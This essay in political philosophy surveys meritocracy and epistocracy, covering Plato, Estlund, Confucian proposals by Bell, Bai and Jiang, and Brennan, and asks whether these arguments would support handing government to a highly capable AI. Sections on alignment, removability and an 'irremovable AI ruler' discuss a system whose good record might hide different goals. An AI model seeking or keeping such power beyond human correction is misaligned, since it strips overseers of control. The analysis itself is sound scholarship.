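# Political meritocracy and rule by highly capable AI

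## What rule by competence means, and how the argument extends to AI

If the most competent candidate should govern, and an AI becomes more competent at governing than any human, then the AI should govern. Philosophers in ancient China and Greece defended the general principle that the most competent should govern, and several living political philosophers have revived it in response to evidence that voters know little about politics. Nearly all of them wrote about human rulers. Whether the principle also supports rule by AI depends on what it means, and on what an AI would have to be like for it to apply.

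### Competence as a title to rule

Political meritocracy is the view that political power should go to people selected for superior ability and virtue. In the *Republic*, Plato compared the state to a ship and argued that only a true pilot, the philosopher-king, could bring it safely to its destination. The British sociologist Michael Young made the word "meritocracy" famous in 1958 with a satire on a society that sorts its members by intelligence and effort. People now use the word for two ideas, one about who should govern and one about who should get jobs and income. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meritocracy* (2023) notes that a person can coherently want merit to decide careers and equal votes to decide laws. The argument about AI concerns only who should govern.

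Epistocracy is a system that distributes political power, wholly or partly, by knowledge or by reliability in reaching correct decisions. The term is the usual Western counterpart of "political meritocracy", which writers in the Confucian tradition prefer, but it does not refer to virtue. Viehoff, in *Authority and Expertise*, distinguishes the regime from one reason for wanting it, the "epistocratic claim" that experts' superior knowledge warrants their authority over everyone else. Someone could reject this claim and still favour the regime on other grounds.

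Definitions also differ on whether power should go to the most competent or to everyone above a threshold. In *Epistocratic Paternalism*, the political philosopher David Estlund (2019) defines epistocracy as a system whose subjects authorize its laws, directly or indirectly, but which sets an unusually high threshold of competence for the right to vote. Everyone who meets the threshold can vote, even if others are much better informed, so no qualified citizen would lose the vote if a more competent AI arrived. The conclusion that the AI should govern follows only from a comparative principle, which gives power to whoever is most competent.

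### Legitimacy, authority and authorization

A ruler has legitimacy if it is morally permissible for them to exercise power over the people they rule. Authority is a right to give commands that others have a duty to obey. A government might have enormous power without legitimacy or authority. Estlund (2008), in *Democratic Authority*, uses taxation to show the difference between the two. If the state's demand for taxes creates no duty to pay, the state lacks the authority to tax. If the state does wrong when it jails people for not paying, it acts illegitimately.

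The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) describes several philosophers who distinguish legitimacy from a duty to obey, holding that a state may rightly issue commands that its citizens have no duty to follow. A defence of AI rule (an arrangement in which an AI system makes binding political decisions) could therefore argue that the system may permissibly enforce its decisions, or make the harder case that people owe it obedience.

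Social scientists often use "legitimacy" in another sense. For Max Weber, a regime was legitimate when its subjects believed in it, whether out of tradition, faith in a leader or trust in legality. "Acceptance" is a better word for this, because whether people accept a ruler doesn't settle whether that ruler has a right to rule.

Authorization is an act by which those ruled give a ruler, or a decision, power over them, whereas competence is a fact about the ruler. Thomas Hobbes and John Locke, the seventeenth-century social contract theorists, both traced political power to such an act, although they disagreed about how much it gives away. But as Estlund remarks, most people never consented to the government they live under, which is partly why expertise is tempting as a replacement.

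### Results and procedure

A person can judge a government by what it achieves or by how it came to hold power and makes its decisions. Joseph Raz's "service conception" of authority mainly concerns results. On his account, a person or institution normally has authority over people if they would act better on the reasons that already apply to them by following its directives than by deciding alone. This test depends on how well people do under the directives, not on how the authority gained its position. Locke instead asked whether individuals had consented to transfer their natural authority to the state. He also limited what the state could then do, so his view is not purely procedural.

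Estlund argues that fair procedure cannot be the only reason democracy matters. If democracy mattered only because it is fair, giving each person an equal chance to affect the outcome, a coin toss between two proposals would do just as well. Everyone would have the same chance of changing the result, which is zero, and there would be no campaign to pay for. Since nobody would accept government by coin toss, Estlund infers that people value voting partly because they expect voters' opinions to be at least somewhat more intelligent than a random choice.

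Democrats who value elections purely as a way of finding right answers have to allow that a better way might replace them, as Estlund's reading of Rousseau illustrates. Rousseau thought that citizens remain free under laws that express the general will, the part of each person's will that all citizens share. He also thought that majority voting under favourable conditions is the most reliable way of discovering it. On Estlund's reading, voting serves only to discover the general will, so an oracle or an elite that did so more reliably would leave every citizen just as free.

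### From expertise to power in three steps

In *Democratic Authority*, Estlund divides the case for rule by the wise into three tenets, a division now commonly used to discuss it. He accepts the truth and knowledge tenets, at least for the sake of argument, but rejects the authority tenet.

The truth tenet is that there are correct standards, independent of the decision procedure, by which political decisions are better or worse. Estlund intends "correct" in a minimal sense: if gender discrimination is unjust, then it is true that gender discrimination is unjust. Anyone who denies the tenet must conclude that most campaigners for civil rights laws are deeply confused about what they are doing, because they usually believe that such laws are right whether or not a majority votes for them.

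According to the knowledge tenet, relatively few people know those standards better than others do. These people need not be infallible. Nor need they be innately superior, since upbringing and education affect moral judgment. The tenet is also compatible with equal respect, which people can be owed even if some judge better than others.

The authority tenet is then the claim that superior knowledge of this kind warrants political authority over others. Estlund's earlier essay *Making truth safe for democracy* has a more cautious version, in which such knowledge is a strong moral reason for holding power but other moral considerations might outweigh it. On that version, showing that someone has this knowledge is not enough to show that they should rule.

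*Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012) groups opponents of rule by the wise by the tenet they reject. Some democrats reject the truth tenet because they treat political answers as purely matters of personal preference, while others reject the knowledge tenet because they hold that political knowledge is evenly spread. Some defenders of epistocracy also avoid the authority tenet. Jason Brennan, in a passage quoted in *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, agrees that expertise is insufficient to justify power and relies instead on an "anti-authority tenet". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to him a related argument that starts from a right not to be subject to high-stakes decisions by incompetent people. That right gives a reason to keep power from some people, but showing who should have it requires a further argument.

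### The argument restated for an AI

Donahue (2025), in *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy*, makes the extension explicit. What he calls AI epistocracy is government by an AI system whose decisions are more likely to be right than those of any single person or any group of people. With Estlund's tenets rewritten to fit, and two premises added, the argument runs as follows:

1. There are correct standards, independent of the decision procedure, by which political decisions are better or worse.
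2. The AI is more reliable at identifying what those standards require than any human or any body of humans.
3. Superior reliability of this kind warrants having political authority over others.
4. The AI is aligned.
5. Other people can tell that it is aligned.

From these premises a defender of AI rule concludes that the AI should have political authority.

The truth tenet applies to AI unchanged, because it concerns decisions, not who makes them. The knowledge tenet becomes more demanding in one way. Estlund's version ranks some citizens above others, whereas Donahue's comparison includes humans acting together. An AI that outperformed each member of a legislature individually, but did worse than the legislature after debate and a vote, would not qualify. Framing the tenet in terms of reliability also avoids the question of whether a machine strictly knows anything. But factual accuracy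 is not enough, because Estlund's standards are normative. A system that could forecast exactly how much unemployment a tax reform would cause would still have to identify how much was worth accepting for greater equality. The form of the argument does not settle whether any system can do this.

Applying the authority tenet to AI requires deciding who has the right to command. Estlund defines authority as a moral power of one agent over others, with the state chiefly in mind. A defender of AI rule could say that the AI itself has this power, or that the state has it and the AI fills an office. In the second case the AI need not be a moral agent, but the defender must explain how the office came to exist and why the AI may fill it.

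Premise 4 is needed because a competent ruler might not have good purposes. For human experts, Estlund sets aside bad faith and weakness of will for simplicity. He thinks the argument needs no special premise about their motives, as long as they are as well-meaning as the typical citizen and the typical citizen leans towards the good. There is no such baseline for an AI, whose goals depend on how its developers built and trained it. A system could be excellent at working out which policy would serve the public but use that skill for something else. An AI is aligned if it reliably pursues its intended goals. Alignment therefore fills only part of the role that virtue has in political meritocracy, because an aligned system might still pursue bad goals. The definition also doesn't specify whose intentions count.

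Premise 5 concerns the people choosing an AI system for a handover, meaning a deliberate transfer of governing power from humans to AI systems for the sake of human interests. They have to identify a suitable system among actual ones. The knowledge tenet doesn't help them do this because, as Estlund points out, it is compatible with complete disagreement about who the better judges are. In the earlier essay he asks, "Who will know the knowers?" John Stuart Mill, who defended extra votes for the educated, granted that when one of two people is wiser, "the difficulty is in ascertaining which of the two it is".

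Results are useful but indirect evidence of merit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes merit, which is internal, from the outcomes it produces. Results can overstate or understate merit. A physicist may have won a Nobel Prize with stolen research, and a more skilled worker may produce less than a rival because racist colleagues will not work properly with him. An AI's good record is likewise indirect evidence of its goals, because a system with different goals might produce the same record for a time.

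### Four roles

"The AI should govern" can describe four different arrangements. An AI adviser makes recommendations and people decide, so this is not yet AI rule. An AI delegate makes binding decisions on a limited matter, on terms that people set and can change. A removable AI officeholder has general governing power, as a prime minister does, but others can dismiss it. An irremovable AI ruler has general power that nobody can take away. Whether an AI is removable depends on what people can do in practice, so a system that a parliament may lawfully dismiss but cannot in fact shut down or manage without is an irremovable ruler.

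An argument for using AI as an adviser does not justify making it a delegate. In Estlund's example, patients have good reason to defer to a doctor's medical expertise, but the doctor's right to operate on them comes mainly from their consent. Similarly, an AI's excellent advice is a reason to keep listening to it, but making that advice binding requires either an authorization or the authority tenet.

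Delegation can often be justified by authorization, without the authority tenet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes proposals in which a democratic process gives a specialized institution, such as the World Health Organization, unilateral power that is narrow or temporary. In a related scheme, "values-only voting", citizens choose the goals and officials choose the means. An AI in the officials' position would need superior knowledge of means but not of justice, as long as the two stay separate, which they do not always do. Dimitri Landa and Ryan Pevnick imagine a public that asks its legislators to minimize the loss of innocent life, and legislators who respond by banning both guns and abortion, which would dismay many of the voters.

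A general officeholder must choose goals as well as means, so success as a delegate is weak evidence of fitness for the larger post. Merit also depends on context, as Einstein's skill at physics gave him no merit as a baseball player. An AI that sets interest rates well has shown competence only at that task, so the case for giving it general power depends on the knowledge tenet in its full, normative form.

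The last move, from a removable ruler to an irremovable one, changes what the evidence has to prove. People who can dismiss an officeholder may reasonably appoint it on good but incomplete evidence, because dismissal limits the harm a mistake can do. If they cannot dismiss it, they have to know beforehand that it will stay competent and aligned for as long as it rules, even in untested circumstances, because they could not act on a later discovery. The move also changes the terms of authorization. For Locke, consent applied to a regime's continuing performance as well as to its founding, and a government that overstepped natural law lost its claim to obedience. Hobbes thought that subjects transfer their rights to a sovereign whose legitimacy is then beyond question for as long as it protects them. Appointing an AI on Locke's terms does not entitle it to keep power on Hobbes's, and even Hobbes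 held that nobody can give up the right to self-preservation.

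## The Confucian case for selecting rulers by ability and virtue

According to the *Analects*, a collection of Confucius's sayings, good government depends on promoting the worthy and talented. Several living philosophers have turned this idea into constitutional proposals. Among the most discussed are Daniel A. Bell, a Canadian political theorist who has taught in Singapore, Hong Kong and mainland China; Tongdong Bai, a philosopher at Fudan University in Shanghai; and Jiang Qing, a Chinese scholar who wants universities to teach Confucian texts in place of Marxist ones. All three would keep some elections but also give people of superior ability and virtue powers that do not come from voters.

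Bell (2012), in *Meritocracy Is a Good Thing*, counts a system as a political meritocracy only if its selection mechanism is designed to choose leaders of high ability and virtue, so a country whose voters happened to elect excellent leaders would not qualify.

### Bell's complaints against one person, one vote

Bell's book *The China Model* (2015) begins with the faults of elections because he expected most Western readers to reject any alternative without considering it. In *Introduction to The China Model*, a reprint of the book's opening, Bell (2018) compares political systems by their consequences. He sets aside the idea that voting is valuable in itself, because philosophers have contested it and surveys suggest that citizens in East Asia value democracy mainly for its results. He grants that rich, stable and free countries are all democracies, but argues that electing a country's top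 leaders has four flaws.

He calls the first "the tyranny of the majority", in which irrational or self-interested majorities can oppress minorities and enact bad policies. Tests of voters' competence might help. In "the tyranny of the minority", small groups with economic power block reforms that would benefit everyone, or lobby for policies that benefit only themselves. A citizen body that excludes the wealthy could counter them. "The tyranny of the voting community" harms people who have no vote, such as foreigners and future generations, whose needs almost always lose out when they seriously conflict with voters' needs. Bell points to Singapore, whose president can veto politicians' attempts to harm the interests of future generations. Under "the tyranny of competitive individualists", electoral contests worsen social conflict and disadvantage people who prefer to settle disputes harmoniously.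 Bell suggests making decisions by consensus as a remedy.

The complaint about nonvoters depends least on voters being foolish. A perfectly informed electorate could still choose to leave its debts to people not yet born. But an unelected government has no automatic reason to care about those people either, so Bell's argument requires leaders with good motives as well as skill.

Bell's argument about China relies on four assumptions: that it is good for a community to have high-quality rulers, that China's one-party system is not about to collapse, that its meritocratic side is partly good, and that it can improve. These are weaker than the claim that meritocracies consistently do better than democracies, which Bell does not make. Someone who accepts all four has a reason to improve how China selects officials, but not yet a reason to abolish elections in a country that already has them.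 Bell does think other countries could adopt parts of the model.

### Three qualities and three levels

Bell argues that the qualities that matter most for leaders of a large, peaceful and modernizing state are intellectual ability, social skills and virtue. Research on business leadership is only a limited guide because, as Bai notes in his 2016 review of *The China Model*, business leaders have simpler goals, chiefly profit, than political leaders do.

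For each quality, Bell suggests a change to China's present system. He would improve examinations so that they test the intellectual abilities politics requires. Social skills are hard to measure directly, so he proposes relying on traits that he thinks indicate them, including age and gender, and he recommends promoting more women. He would use peer review more systematically to find officials who want to serve the public. In a reply to critics, Bell (2017) sets a low minimum for virtue, which is that officials should not misuse public resources for private ends. He concedes there that China's system may have promoted able people but clearly did a poor job of promoting virtuous ones.

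Bell considers three ways of combining meritocracy with democracy. One would work at the level of the voter, for instance by giving educated people extra votes, but he thinks it politically unrealistic. Another would put an elected house beside a house of meritocrats in the central government. Bell used to champion this design but gave it up because, according to Bai's review, he came to think that once people feel empowered by one person, one vote, the elected house will overshadow the other. A Confucian heritage would not prevent this, since Japan, South Korea and Taiwan all chose electoral democracy over a hybrid regime.

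Bell's preferred model is vertical, with "democracy at the bottom, experimentation in the middle, and meritocracy at the top". Andrew Nathan, in The National Interest's *Beijing Bull*, explains that by the bottom Bell means the village, which China does not formally count as a level of government. Bell would also like elections somewhat higher up, but considers them impossible for now, and he does not want them at the national level. In the middle, jurisdictions have some freedom to try policies and find ones that work. At the top, leaders rise by ability and virtue, without competitive elections.

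Bell identifies three dangers in such a system. Able rulers may abuse their power, which he would counter with measures such as independent supervisory bodies and higher salaries. The hierarchy may become rigid, so he would open the ruling party to diverse social groups and new ideas of merit. And people outside the power structure may see no reason why these leaders should rule them. He thinks only wider participation, including some form of explicit consent, can solve this third problem. A government might eventually hold a referendum on the whole system. Mang, in *Political Meritocracy and Its Betrayal*, reports that Bell suggests a term of perhaps fifty years, long enough to recruit and train leaders. So even Bell would have the system rest on popular authorization as well as competence.

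### Bai's two chambers

*A Moderate, A-metaphysical, and Hierarchical Proposal to Save Liberal Orders* (Bai 2022) summarizes the argument of Bai's book *Against Political Equality* (2019). The argument starts from Mencius, a Confucian of the fourth century BCE, who held that all human beings are born with compassion and with the same potential to develop it fully. In practice only a few do so, even when the government has done its duty to help everyone. Bai concludes that government should be of the people and for the people, but he has reservations about government by the people. He offers this as a philosophical ideal and objects when reviewers take it for a defence of China's present government.

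In *Rescuing Democracy on the Path to Meritocracy*, Lai describes governing "for the people" as a duty not only to keep order and prevent hunger but also to provide the conditions in which people can secure their material and moral interests. Lai also lists four ways in which, according to Bai, democracies fail this standard: citizens distrust experts and authorities, nonvoters are neglected, vocal and influential groups drown out powerless minorities, and many citizens know too little to tell which policies serve their own interests. Bai calls climate change the "perfect storm" produced by all four. He blames these problems on the reliance on one person, one vote, so he thinks reforms that keep equal voting are inadequate.

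Bai's remedy is a hybrid regime, a constitution that combines elected bodies with bodies selected for competence. Local communities would govern themselves with full popular participation. Above that level, an upper house of meritocrats would check a popularly elected lower house. Mang reports that Bai, in an earlier book, wanted the upper house to consist of people who hold to the basic ideas of Confucianism and enter through examination or recommendation.

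The regime would keep the rule of law and basic human rights. Bai calls liberalism "the real gem" of liberal democracy and wants to protect it by limiting democracy. He argues that Confucians can support rights without accepting a Western theory of individual autonomy, for example by restating rights as duties or relating them to some higher good. The American philosopher John Rawls allowed economic inequalities only if they bring the greatest benefit to the least advantaged, and Bai applies the same test to inequalities in political power.

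This makes his argument instrumental, since the meritocrats deserve a greater say only because everyone does better as a result. Wall (2022), in *Natural Aristocracy, Instrumentalism, Equality and Excellence*, thinks the argument should go further. Suppose Plato's ship carries a second sailor who would steer just as well as the true navigator, but by luck. If only results mattered, it would make no difference who took the helm. Wall judges that only the navigator has a valid claim to it, because it is fitting that people competent to do a task should do it. On this view, which he calls natural aristocracy, the most competent have a claim to a greater say apart from the benefits they bring.

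Bai declines to argue that able and virtuous people naturally deserve to rule, because he worries that such ideas lead back to a metaphysical and potentially oppressive politics. On his more modest view, meritocrats have a claim to power only as long as no other arrangement would serve people better.

### Jiang's three houses

Jiang proposes the system furthest from electoral democracy. He holds that political power needs three sources of legitimacy: heaven, meaning a sacred and transcendent morality; earth, meaning the wisdom of history and culture; and the will of the people. Each would have its own house in the legislature. Confucian scholars would enter the House of Ru by recommendation and nomination. Members of the House of the Nation would inherit their seats or be appointed, and voters would elect the House of the People. A bill would need the support of at least two houses.

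The three houses are supposed to balance one another, but Mang points out that the House of Ru would have a permanent veto over laws proposed by the House of the People. That gives one moral tradition the final say. Bai also wants to check voters but, as Mang notes, worries about making Confucianism a national religion in a society as pluralistic as modern China.

### What counts as merit

The Mohists, followers of Mo Di in the fifth century BCE, shared the Confucian view that merit should decide who holds office. They complained that rulers used good sense in small matters but not in large ones. A king who wants an ox butchered sends for a skilled butcher, and if his horse is sick he sends for someone who can cure horses, yet he gives the offices of state to relatives, the rich and the good-looking.

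For the Mohists, merit in government meant the ability to bring about wealth, a large population and good order. By wealth they meant enough for everyone to live on, and they opposed luxury. Constant warfare and famine were killing people, so a large population was a reasonable aim. The Mohists tested claims against precedents, what ordinary people see and hear, and whether a policy based on the claim benefits the state and its people. Anyone could in principle apply these tests. A good official had to understand them unusually well and be able to act on that understanding, but needed no special moral cultivation.

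Xunzi, a Confucian of the third century BCE, thought that no code of laws could replace the judgment of a gentleman, his term for a morally cultivated person. He admitted that a gentleman knows less about soil than a farmer and less about prices than a merchant. But a gentleman is good at judging people, giving them suitable posts and responding properly as circumstances change. Xunzi compared the rituals that order society to markers that show people where to ford a river. If a flood shifts the riverbed, someone who understands the purpose of the markers has to move them.

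Xunzi also considered a ruler he called a hegemon, who keeps his promises and runs an orderly state without being fully virtuous. Such a ruler is much better than most, but since he has not fully taken the right values to heart, other motives may lead him astray, and he may not recognize when an inherited law needs changing. Han Fei, writing later in the same century, by contrast regarded moral virtue as a dangerous basis for politics and wanted officials with particular technical skills, working under fixed laws. The *Laozi*, the classic text of Daoism, also warns that striving after Confucian virtues creates the artificial desires and divisions that lead to conflict.

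The dispute affects what a selector should look for. On the Mohist view, good results show most of what one needs to know about an official. If Xunzi is right, two officials with identical results may differ in the quality that matters most, because one would stop being honest once honesty brought no advantage.

### Examinations, recommendation and records

Modern proposals draw on three main ways of finding suitable people, one of which is examinations. China's imperial examination, the *keju*, selected officials by testing them on a Confucian syllabus, and Bell proposes an updated version. People without connections can take examinations, and it is hard to succeed in them through family connections alone. But examinations mostly measure intellect, so a dishonest candidate can still do well.

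Recommendation draws on what colleagues have seen of a person over the years, so it is better suited than examinations to judging character. Jiang would use it for his House of Ru, and Bai allows it as an alternative to examinations. Bell's peer review applies the same idea to promotions. The obvious risk is that people will recommend their friends.

Under the third method, officials earn higher posts by their records in lower ones. The *Mozi*, the Mohists' book, praises ancient kings who matched salaries to achievements and demoted people without ability. Xunzi describes a ladder of offices in which clerks at the bottom must be honest and careful, while chief ministers must understand why the rituals and laws exist. The value of a record depends on the standard used to judge it. Bell thinks that economic growth can no longer be the sole measure of an official's performance, and proposes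 a "Harmony Index" that would rank places by how peaceful their social relations are and how much they respect diversity. He acknowledges a large gap between this ideal of promotion and China's practice.

### Stability among citizens who disagree

All these methods assume some agreement about what makes a good ruler. Baldwin Wong, in *What's wrong with the idea of letting virtuous elites rule?*, argues that modern societies lack this agreement, and that a Confucian meritocracy would therefore be unstable even if it selected its elites fairly. Football fans can agree that Lionel Messi is an elite player because they agree on what football players should do, but citizens disagree about what governments should do. Even those who accept the same goals rank them differently. A voter who puts growth above clean air will have a different idea of the best minister from one who puts clean air first.

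Citizens whose priorities differ from the rulers' have little chance to change the country's direction. Wong predicts that they will feel estranged from their government. Most of the time they will ignore politics and obey out of habit or fear. When a policy severely damages their basic interests, apathy will turn into riots and vigilantism, and then back into apathy. Democracies have angry citizens too, but protesters there can stop protesting and wait for the next election.

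Tang (2022), in *Is Confucian Political Meritocracy a Viable Alternative to Democracy?*, finds a related problem in China. Both the late Qing reformers and the Communist Party taught people to assume they are equals, and in Tang's view no government there can now openly justify itself by natural inequality. The party never tries to. The demand for self-government is also not simply a Western import. The Confucian scholar Liang Qichao (d. 1929) criticized Chinese political thought for saying so much about rule for the people and almost nothing about rule by them. Mang expects coercion to make matters worse, since rulers who will not submit to elections have to suppress their opponents, whose resentment then leads to violence and further repression.

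Bell can reply that his model includes a referendum and wider participation below the top level of government. But a referendum every fifty years gives most people only one or two chances in a lifetime to reject the system, which is a poor substitute for regular elections. Bai has a better reply because his regime includes local self-government and an elected house, partly, as Wall notes, to let citizens express dissatisfaction with their rulers. Wong's evidence comes from authoritarian societies without peaceful ways to bring about political change, so it counts more heavily against Bell's model than against Bai's. How much more depends on the elected house's power. Tang says that its members would need the upper house's approval to take their seats, in which case the upper house might keep out the candidates that dissatisfied citizens elect.

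### Whether democracy could meet Bai's aims

Lai accepts Bai's complaints about existing democracies but argues that Bai's remedy would make itself unnecessary. Bai holds that a meritocracy has no right to rule if the people are politically incompetent because the state failed to provide education and basic goods. Lai calls this the anti-obscurantism clause. It prevents an elite from keeping people ignorant and then citing their ignorance as a reason to exclude them.

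Meeting this condition would require enormous reforms. Poverty, bad schools, sexism and standardized tests that penalize disadvantaged children all stop people from developing their abilities, and Lai is unsure whether any state can remove such obstacles. If one could, a fair comparison would have to allow democracy the same reforms. Its citizens would then be better educated, more compassionate and harder to deceive, which would reduce many of the democratic faults that were supposed to justify the upper house. For instance, Lai cites research that found education to be the strongest predictor of whether people are aware of climate change.

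Lai thinks a democracy could work well without every voter having the wisdom of a Confucian official, if citizens were only slightly more likely than chance to vote correctly. He refers to the Condorcet jury theorem, which shows how small advantages add up in large groups. If 10,001 people vote independently on a question with two possible answers, and each has a 51 per cent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time. Real voters are not independent, because they read the same news and may believe the same falsehoods. Lai thinks the theorem's assumptions need not hold strictly, but a successful disinformation campaign could push most voters' chances of being right below 50 per cent at once, and a larger electorate would then be more likely to choose the wrong answer.

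Bai has answered a similar challenge from Yarren Hominh, who argues in *In Defense of Political Equality* (2022) that Bai overlooks the role of capitalism. According to Hominh, market competition trains people to put their own interests first, so a meritocracy that leaves capitalism alone will decay into an oligarchy. He would rather raise everyone's moral and intellectual capacity. Bai replies that as long as people remain unequal in that capacity, those with more of it should have a bigger voice. He also doubts that the inequality will end, since on his Mencian view most people fail to develop their potential even under a government that does everything it should.

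Bai's case depends heavily on that last claim, which is hard to test. Tang objects that nobody can tell natural limits apart from the effects of censorship, poor information and political powerlessness, because no society has removed all three. Lai's argument is therefore strong against anyone who compares an ideal meritocracy with democracies as they are. It is weaker against using an upper house as a stopgap, as long as its members would give up their extra power once citizens no longer needed them to have it. Better education also doesn't give foreigners or future generations a vote. Lai hopes that more compassionate citizens would look after them, and adds that environmental protection often serves voters' own medium-term interests.

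### The criteria for a ruler

These writers would not all accept the same list. Han Fei would strike out virtue, and Jiang would add fidelity to the Confucian tradition. Drawing mainly on Bell, Bai and Xunzi, the Confucian view asks the following of any ruler:

- **Intellectual ability.** The ruler understands public affairs well enough to work out what would serve the common good.
- **Social skill.** The ruler can work with other people and get policies carried out. Wall adds tact, resourcefulness and perhaps cunning.
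- **Virtue.** At a minimum, the ruler does not use public resources for private ends. More fully, the ruler cares about the people, including those without a vote, and would go on doing so if it stopped being advantageous.
- **Judgment.** The ruler knows what laws and customs are for, and can tell when changed circumstances require changing them.
- **Proven merit.** The ruler has shown these qualities through examinations, the judgment of colleagues or a record in lower office, in a competition open to everyone.
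- **Service.** The ruler advances people's material and moral interests, which includes giving them the education they would need to take part in government themselves.
- **Limits.** The ruler respects basic rights and the rule of law.
- **Consent.** The people have some way of accepting or rejecting the system under which the ruler governs. Bell thinks a meritocracy may eventually need a referendum for this, while Bai keeps an elected house.

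## The epistocratic case for weighting power by knowledge

Jason Brennan, an American political philosopher and the most prominent living defender of epistocracy, argues that democracies wrong their citizens by letting ignorant, irrational or prejudiced voters choose governments. He concludes that knowledge should affect how much say each person gets. While Confucian meritocrats focus on what qualifies someone to rule, Brennan focuses on what disqualifies someone from having power over others, including the small share that comes with a vote.

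### The competence principle

*The Right to a Competent Electorate* (Brennan, 2011) begins with criminal juries. Brennan imagines jurors who convict without paying attention to the trial, jurors who convict because they believe a conspiracy theory, and Christian jurors who convict a man for being a Muslim. He argues that it would be unjust for a government to knowingly enforce these verdicts, and that the defendants would have no duty to submit to them. *Against Democracy* (Brennan, 2016) adds a jury that cannot follow the case and a jury that takes bribes, according to *Finding the Epistocrats* (Kogelmann, 2022).

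Brennan derives the competence principle from such cases. Under this principle, it is unjust to use force or threats of force to deprive people of life, liberty or property, or to alter their life prospects significantly, if an incompetent or morally unreasonable body made the decision. The same applies if a normally competent body made that particular decision incompetently or unreasonably. The principle covers bad faith as well as ignorance. Brennan uses "morally unreasonable" as a placeholder for whatever the correct account of unreasonableness turns out to be.

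The principle applies to each decision separately. A jury that ignored the evidence in one case cannot defend that verdict by pointing to other cases it decided well. It also concerns how people decide, whether or not they get the right answer. Brennan imagines a physician who asks a witch doctor what to prescribe, and the witch doctor throws alphabet soup into burnt animal fat and reads the letters. Even if the letters happen to spell the right drug, the physician has wronged the patient by taking such a risk.

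Brennan replaces the authority tenet with an anti-authority tenet, which holds that people's ignorance, incompetence or moral unreasonableness about politics can justify denying them authority over others. This gives a reason to exclude some people from power, but it leaves open who should rule, or whether anyone should.

### From jurors to voters

Governments, like juries, make high-stakes decisions and impose them by force. A central bank's mistakes can turn a recession into a depression, and citizens cannot opt out. Brennan concludes that citizens have a right to competent police officers, judges and ministers. He argues that they have a right to competent voters too, because voters choose these officials and their mistakes harm other people, such as children, resident foreigners and the minority who voted sensibly. He thinks a majority that picks a president at random, or because he is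 white, treats these people as negligently as the bad juries treat defendants.

One objection is that an electorate can be competent even if most of its members are not. If ignorant voters choose at random, their votes roughly cancel out and a small informed minority decides the result. Theorists call this the "miracle of aggregation". Brennan answers that voters' errors are not random, and that errors that lean the same way add up instead of cancelling out. He cites the economist Bryan Caplan, who found that voters make systematic mistakes about economics, and the political scientist Scott Althaus, who found that informed citizens have systematically different preferences from uninformed ones.

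Another objection is that a single vote almost never changes the result, so no individual voter has power over anyone. Brennan replies that voters still share the authority to make fundamental decisions. If some jurors were rabid racists, the jury's verdict against a black defendant would lose its authority even if the other jurors were reasonable. He adds that the tiny effect of each vote is part of the problem, because it gives people little reason to study the issues.

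The analogy is weaker than these replies make it seem. A verdict takes effect directly, whereas voters choose people who then make decisions, often with advice from civil servants and under review by courts. Brennan grants that good policies can follow bad voting. So the analogy supports a right to competent officials more strongly than a right to competent voters. The case for a right to competent voters depends on how many of the voters' mistakes end up in policy.

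Testing voters also cannot guarantee what the principle demands. People who pass an exam can still choose a president for his looks, so an epistocracy would sometimes violate the principle too. How much voters need to know may also vary. *Democratic Legitimacy and the Competence Obligation* argues that the competence voters owe one another rises with the significance of the vote's consequences. On that view, voters need more competence for a referendum on going to war than for one on a new flag, so no single pass mark would suit both.

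Brennan can accept some of this because he only needs to show that a voter exam would be less unjust than universal suffrage. He grants, for the sake of argument, Estlund's objection that reasonable people will never all agree on a test of competence. But they could equally object to any voting age, since some seventeen-year-olds understand politics better than many adults. Brennan considers that injustice minor, because age limits roughly track a real difference and children grow out of them. He argues that an exam would be about as unjust as an age limit, while universal suffrage is like enforcing the verdicts of juries known to be incompetent. The comparison with age is inexact, though, because everyone starts life below the voting age and almost everyone reaches it, while some adults might fail an exam every time.

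### Why Brennan does not need philosopher-kings

In his post *Return of the Philosopher King?* on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians, Brennan says that Plato was right that philosopher-kings would govern better than a democracy, and Aristotle was right that none are available. He thinks governing is too difficult for any one person, and an office with so much discretion would attract people who would abuse it. His argument doesn't need such rulers because it requires only that incompetent people have less power. In most of his proposals, a large part of the public still votes and elected representatives still govern.

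He argues that if some form of epistocracy would perform better than democracy, flaws included, people should adopt it. He also argues that there are good grounds to presume some feasible form would, and that if the two perform equally well, either is just. He stops short of claiming that epistocracy is better, and admits that the evidence is incomplete because nobody has tried the most promising forms.

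A highly capable AI might weaken one of Brennan's reasons for giving up on philosopher-kings, since it may be able to do a task that is too difficult for any one person. His other reason would remain, because an office with unlimited discretion would still attract people who wanted to control the AI that held it. Donahue goes further, arguing that the most popular objections to epistocracy do not apply to AI. But the competence principle only sets a threshold, so it does not by itself support replacing competent human voters with a more capable AI.

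### The forms of epistocracy

Under restricted suffrage, the simplest form of epistocracy, citizens would have to pass a test before they could vote. Kogelmann quotes Brennan's suggestions for the United States, which include using questions from the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, or requiring passing scores on the high-school Advanced Placement exams in economics and political science. Brennan recognizes that parties might fight to control the agency that writes the exam and use it to exclude their opponents' supporters. He would start with a trial in one relatively uncorrupt state, such as New Hampshire.

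Kogelmann thinks an exam could test voters' knowledge and reasoning but not whether they want to do what is right, which Brennan's own jury examples show they also need. Anyone can claim good motives, and a well-informed electorate could still vote for racial segregation, or to take the property of people who failed the exam. In *The Case for Epistocratic Republicanism*, Blunt (2020) discusses Brennan's reply to such worries, which is that people without the vote are safe as long as others like them have it and courts enforce everyone's rights impartially. Blunt answers that even people whose rights are secure suffer a kind of domination if others have fixed their place in society and they cannot contest it.

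Under plural voting, every voter has at least one vote and some have more. Mill wanted to give extra votes to the better educated. He thought that taking part in politics improves people, but he worried that too many voters would choose badly. Plural voting does not take away anyone's vote, although a minority with enough extra votes could leave the majority with little influence.

The political theorist Claudio López-Guerra proposed the enfranchisement lottery, in which nobody could vote by default. Before each election, a lottery would select thousands of citizens, who would earn the vote by meeting in small groups to learn about the options. Random selection gives everyone the same chance of taking part, and the training comes after selection, so the scheme does not favour people who already know a lot. But Ahlstrom-Vij (2022), in *The Case for Modelled Democracy*, doubts that a short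 course can make people well informed, because political knowledge includes habits of thought that take longer to acquire.

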